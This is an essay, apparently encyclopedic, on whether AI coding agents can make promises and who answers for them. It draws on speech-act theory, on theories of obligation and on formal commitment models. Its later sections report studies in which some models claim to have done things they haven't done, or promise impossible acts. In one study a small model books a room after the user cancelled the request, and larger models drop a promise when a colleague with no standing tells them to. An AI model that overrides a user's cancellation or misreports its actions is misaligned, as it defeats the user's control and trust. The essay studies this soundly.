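If the agent then edits the settings, the prediction in the first sentence was wrong, and the user can complain only if the agent had poor grounds for it. The second sentence reports an intention, and the report may have been true when the agent made it, since intentions can change. The user can reasonably expect the agent to tell her that its intention has changed. If the agent promised not to edit the settings, however, telling her is not enough, because it needed her permission.

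Agents more often write "I will leave the database settings alone", which could be any of the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* makes the same point about "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, an order or a threat. The context usually shows which is meant. If the user has just asked whether she can go home without worrying about the database, the agent's sentence sounds like a promise. It sounds more like a report if it is the fourth item in a list of steps.

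Some computer scientists use "promise" more loosely. In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026), a promise is a one-sided statement of intent that implies no obligation for anyone. *Decision Taking versus Promise Issuing* (Bergstra, 2013) similarly treats promising as expressing an intention, which other agents use to form expectations and adjust their trust. In this sense, almost any plan an agent shows to someone is a promise, but the agent is not obligated to follow it.

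### The conditions for a promise

Austin, in *How To Do Things with Words*, observed that someone who says "I promise" or "I bet" is doing something rather than describing it. For this to go right, he wrote, there must be an accepted procedure, the people and circumstances must suit it, and everyone must carry it out correctly and completely. The participants must also have the thoughts and intentions the procedure requires, and must later act on them.

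A failure in the procedure is a *misfire*, and the act doesn't take place, as when a ship's purser conducts a wedding that only the captain may conduct. If only the intention or the later conduct is missing, the failure is an *abuse*, and the act still takes place, so a man who promises with no intention of keeping his word has still promised. Austin preferred the plain saying that "our word is our bond" to the view that a promise is really an inward act, which he thought gives every cheat an excuse.

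On Austin's account, doubts about whether an agent has intentions don't settle whether it can promise. An agent without intentions can still make a promise, though an insincere one, if it is a suitable party to the procedure. If it isn't a suitable party, its promise is void, like a marriage performed by the purser, even if it does what it said.

Searle's *What is a Speech Act?* (1965) gives nine conditions for a sincere promise. The table combines the two conditions about the content of the sentence into one.

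| Condition | The coding agent |
|---|---|
| Both sides understand the language, and nobody is joking, acting or under duress | Met, if using the language competently counts as understanding it |
| The sentence is about a future act of the speaker, which can include refraining | Met |
| The hearer wants the act, and the speaker believes that she does | The user wants it; whether the agent has beliefs is disputed |
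| It isn't obvious that the speaker will do it anyway | Met |
| The speaker intends to do it | Disputed |
| The speaker intends the sentence to put him under an obligation | Disputed |
| The speaker intends the hearer to recognise his intentions through the meaning of his words | Disputed |
| The rules of the language make the sentence a promise | Met for "I promise", unclear for "I will" |

Searle allowed for insincere promises by relaxing the condition that the speaker intends to do what he promises. The speaker needs only to intend that his words make him responsible for having that intention. But he still has to intend to take on an obligation, and Searle thought that a speaker who could prove he didn't intend to take one on would prove that he hadn't promised. An agent with no intentions therefore can't promise on Searle's account, though it might be able to on Austin's.

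In Searle's sense, speakers can promise only their own acts, so "A colleague will call you back", the kind of thing agents often say, is not a promise. *Empty Commitments* counts such replies as failures if the agent has no way to pass on the request. It also counts "I'll remind you tomorrow" from an agent that runs only when the user writes. Four small open models with no tools and no information about their set-up failed in 45.9 per cent of replies, either by promising something impossible or by claiming to have done it already. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 per cent. Telling the small models what their set-up allowed cut their failures by nearly half.

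A person who promises something impossible has usually misjudged her own abilities, but these models often lacked facts that their operators could have supplied in a short paragraph. If a user misses an appointment because a promised reminder never came, she has good reason to complain to the operators who left out those facts.

### Why promises bind

Philosophers disagree about how speaking can create an obligation. David Hume compared this to transubstantiation, in which saying certain words is supposed to change the nature of an object.

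T. M. Scanlon bases the obligation on expectations. His Principle F, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes in full, applies when a speaker deliberately leads a listener to expect that he will do something. He must know that she wants to be sure of it, be trying to assure her, and have good reason to think he has succeeded. She must know all this, and both must know that she knows. He is then obligated to do it unless she agrees otherwise or he has a special justification. A breach can wrong her even if she loses nothing, so the coding agent's user could invoke Principle F to complain about the edit even if it did no harm.

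A common objection is that this account is circular. The user would naturally expect the agent to leave the settings alone because its promise obliges it to, but on Scanlon's view that obligation exists only once she has the expectation. The objection has less force when she has another reason to expect this. She may have watched the agent keep to its limits in a hundred earlier jobs, or know that a hook blocks the edit.

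Scanlon himself discussed the example of a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes him any more. If his promises create no expectations, he seems to owe nothing when he makes another. By the same reasoning, an unreliable agent would owe less than a reliable one. A user who has read how often models don't follow their stated plans would have less of a claim than a trusting user, although both received the same promise. That seems wrong, at least if a company charges them both for the same service.

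The rival account holds that a promise transfers a right. H. L. A. Hart wrote that the promisee gains temporary authority over the other person's choice in one matter. David Owens argues that people often want this authority for its own sake, apart from any wish to know what will happen. If you promise me a lift home, I get to decide whether you drive me, even if I never doubted that you would. The unreliable friend still owes what he promises even if no one believes him, because he has handed over a right.

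This account raises a different difficulty for agents. A person who promises gives up some of her freedom to choose, but a coding agent already works under its user's instructions. The user could have told the agent to leave the settings alone, so it isn't clear what further authority its promise could give her. The promise might still matter when other people can also instruct the agent. If the agent has promised the user to leave the settings alone, her colleague shouldn't be able to release it from that promise.

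### Who owes the user

Under Principle F, the agent itself can owe the user something only if it knows what she wants and intends to assure her, and whether agents have intentions is disputed. Hart's account requires the agent to have a freedom of its own that it can give up. The obligation may more plausibly fall on the deployer, which runs the agent and offers it to users, or on the developer, which trained the model. These can be the same company. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly divides the system into a coordinating program, a model provider and independent tools, each of which has to rely on the others to do their part.

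A deployer can meet much of Principle F. It knows that users want assurance before they leave an agent alone with their files, and it profits when they feel assured. It may not have intended this user to form this expectation, but it released a product that it expected to make such statements. On the rights account, a deployer can give customers a right to performance, as it does in every contract. Whether the agent's message gives the user that right depends on whether the deployer authorised the agent to make such promises, as with a sales assistant who offers a refund.

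A developer that had no dealings with the user has a weaker link to her, since it made her no promise and may not know what the deployer told the model to do. It could still have wronged her by misleading people about how reliably the model follows a plan. A user who runs an open model with her own program is herself the deployer, and it may be that nobody else has promised her anything.

Several philosophers defend versions of the view that a machine speaks as a proxy for people. Philip Nickel wrote in 2013 that it would be "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for its promise. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel attribute the machine's speech to the engineers who designed it.

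Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks a proxy such as the manufacturer can't always answer for a chatbot's promises. He imagines a home assistant, Alexa 2.0, that learns its owner's habits over a year. If she orders chocolate through it and gets socks, Amazon owes her the chocolate. But if Alexa agrees to turn the oven on at six and doesn't, she can hardly complain to Amazon, which told her that the product would make mistakes while it learned. No engineer controlled or could have predicted that failure. Yet a promise always creates an obligation to a particular person, so somebody should be answerable to her. Löhr concludes that we must either stretch the notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that they don't really speak and that we have no words for what they do.

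His argument depends heavily on the system learning as it is used. An ordinary coding agent runs on a model that doesn't change as the user works with it, and the deployer can test its behavior before selling access to it. We also hold employers to many promises their staff make in the course of their work, even though employers don't control every sentence their staff say. There may well be a gap in the oven case, where the company disclaimed what went wrong, but it seems to be one that the company's terms of sale created and different terms could close.

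### Whether an artificial agent can promise

Philosophers have recently written more about whether machines can assert things than about whether they can promise. Asserting is like promising in that a speaker who turns out to be wrong has to answer for it.

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and those it deals with can sanction it. They allow that models trained for correctness may meet the first requirement, but argue that these models can't be sanctioned. In a passage that Löhr quotes, they explain that users can lower their opinion of a chatbot, but that this isn't bad for the chatbot because it has no interests. The argument seems even stronger for promises, since a promise differs from a plan mostly in making the speaker answerable. Someone could reply that an agent loses permissions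 when it breaks its word and that training changes it. Butlin and Viebahn would presumably answer that these are adjustments, like recalibrating a thermometer, unless something can go badly for the agent itself.

Apologies present a similar problem. *Beyond Bullshit* argues that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, because they lack capacities that a real apology requires. If so, an agent that breaks a promise can repair the damage and report it, but can't offer the real apology we expect from a person.

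Others doubt that models can be partners in conversation. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models can't be cooperative speakers, because cooperative speakers respect each other, we owe respect to anyone who respects us, and we don't owe respect to language models. This may be right about conversation at its best, but promising doesn't require respect. A swindler can make a promise to a victim he doesn't respect, and she can still hold him to it. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that models can't learn causal relations, so they can't understand other minds, which are causes of what people do, and therefore can't perform speech acts. His conclusion would also cover promises, but experiments could overturn the premise that models can't learn causal relations.

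*Chatting with Bots* (2024) examines how people come to make assertions and argues for an intermediate category, proto-assertion. It counts at least some chatbots as borderline cases of the ability to assert. One could extend this idea to promises. A small child says "I promise" before she understands obligations, and her parents hold her to it anyway, partly so that she will learn. The comparison supports giving an agent's promise some weight, but parents also take responsibility for what their child has promised.

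*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that a speaker's standing comes from a position in a human practice rather than from a special capacity. In that practice, people keep score by tracking what each of them has committed to. Models produce outputs for people to assess but don't keep score themselves, so they don't have that standing, though this could change if the practice did.

None of this helps someone who receives an email promising a report by Friday and can't tell whether a colleague or a model wrote it. In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens asks whether such an email contains a promise at all. If the colleague let a model send it in her name, the proxy view sensibly implies that she owes the report.

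### Commitments as public records

Designers of systems with several software agents needed a notion of obligation that they could apply without settling these questions. In 1995 Cristiano Castelfranchi distinguished an agent's commitment to its own plan from its commitment to another agent, who gains a claim on it. Munindar Singh later gave such *social commitments* a formal structure. In a common notation,

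$$C(x, y, \varphi, \alpha)$$

means that the debtor $x$ owes the creditor $y$ the result $\alpha$ once the condition $\varphi$ holds. The debtor creates the commitment, usually by sending a message, and discharges it by bringing about the result. The debtor can also cancel it, which may call for compensation, whereas the creditor can release the debtor from it and leave nothing owing.

Suppose the user asks for tests and the coding agent replies, "I'll run them once the patch is in." The agent is the debtor, the user is the creditor, the patch is the condition and the test run is the result. A reader can tell what happens to the commitment from the log alone.

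| Event in the log | Effect on the commitment |
|---|---|
| The agent sends its reply | Creates it |
| The agent saves the patch | Makes it due |
| The agent runs the tests | Discharges it |
| The user writes "Skip the tests" before the agent runs them | Releases the agent |
| The agent writes "I won't be running the tests" | Cancels it, and the user may object |
| The agent closes the job without running them | Violates it |

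A simple program could apply these rules without any information about what the agent believed or intended. An agent would owe the same whether or not it meant to run the tests. The rules also work if the agent's message creates a debt for the company that deployed the agent. They don't show that anyone is morally bound, only what counts as owed under rules that people have adopted. But a user and a company can use them to agree about whether a debt exists while disagreeing about the agent's mind.

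Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, used this structure to test whether models respect the creditor's position. In a simulated office chat, a shared assistant promises Alice to do something later, such as booking a room once an agenda is final. Someone then cancels the request. A person has standing if she can release the assistant from its promise. Alice has standing, and so does anyone she has put in charge of the decision or whom the operator's policy allows to cancel. Her manager's rank alone doesn't give him her claim, so he has standing only if Alice or the policy gives it to him.

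Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69 per cent of runs after Alice herself had cancelled it. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then booked the room anyway when the agenda was ready. Larger models almost never did this, but they let people with no standing cancel the promise. Without a policy on who could cancel, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89 per cent of runs after a colleague told it to, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83 per cent. When nobody had cancelled the promise, they dropped it in 31 and 17 per cent of runs, respectively.

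The mistakes had different remedies. A paragraph stating who could cancel a request made the larger models check with Alice much more often. Overall accuracy rose from 35 to 63 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B and from 50 to 81 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol. The paragraph did little for the small models that ignored Alice's cancellation. These models needed a record of whether the promise still stood. When agents kept this record themselves, four of the five models tested stopped carrying out promises that the creditor had released them from.

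Wei and colleagues' results show that an agent can follow instructions well and still handle obligations badly, because the latest instruction may come from someone who has no right to give it. The results don't show how models treat promises they make themselves, since the researchers wrote the assistant's promise for it. A ledger of what the agent owes to whom is a simple form of the scorekeeping that *Asymmetric Communication* finds missing in machines, although recording an obligation doesn't amount to holding someone to it.

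### What makes people keep their word

An obligation doesn't by itself explain why people meet it. An experiment on human promise-keeping found no support for the idea that people keep promises simply because they like their actions to match their words. The experiment varied whether a written promise reached the person it addressed. Someone who only wanted to be consistent would have as much reason to keep an undelivered promise as a delivered one, since she wrote the same words in both cases.

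People may instead keep promises because somebody is counting on them, as Scanlon's account would suggest, or because somebody now has a claim on them, as Hart's would. Or perhaps most people who promise already meant to do the thing, and promising changes little. The lack of support for a wish to be consistent also doesn't rule out a weak wish, or a strong one in some people.

The result weakens the argument that an agent will feel bound by its own words because a person would, since words alone don't seem to make people feel bound. It isn't direct evidence about agents, whose habits come from training. But Lorè, Zhu and Heydari found something similar in two small models, whose own messages steadied their behavior less than their partners' messages did.

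Agents could also differ from people in the opposite direction. An agent's promise stays in its context whether or not anyone receives it, and may guide its next action simply by being there. Researchers could test this by having an agent promise a user that it will run the tests on its code, then telling it in half of the trials that the message failed to send. Other trials would include no promise, to show how often the agent runs the tests anyway. If the agent ran them more often after promising, and equally often whether or not the message arrived, the promise would be working as a plan, and owing something to the user would have no added effect. If it ran them less often when the message failed to send, it would matter to the agent whether the user had received the promise, though perhaps only because it expected someone to check.
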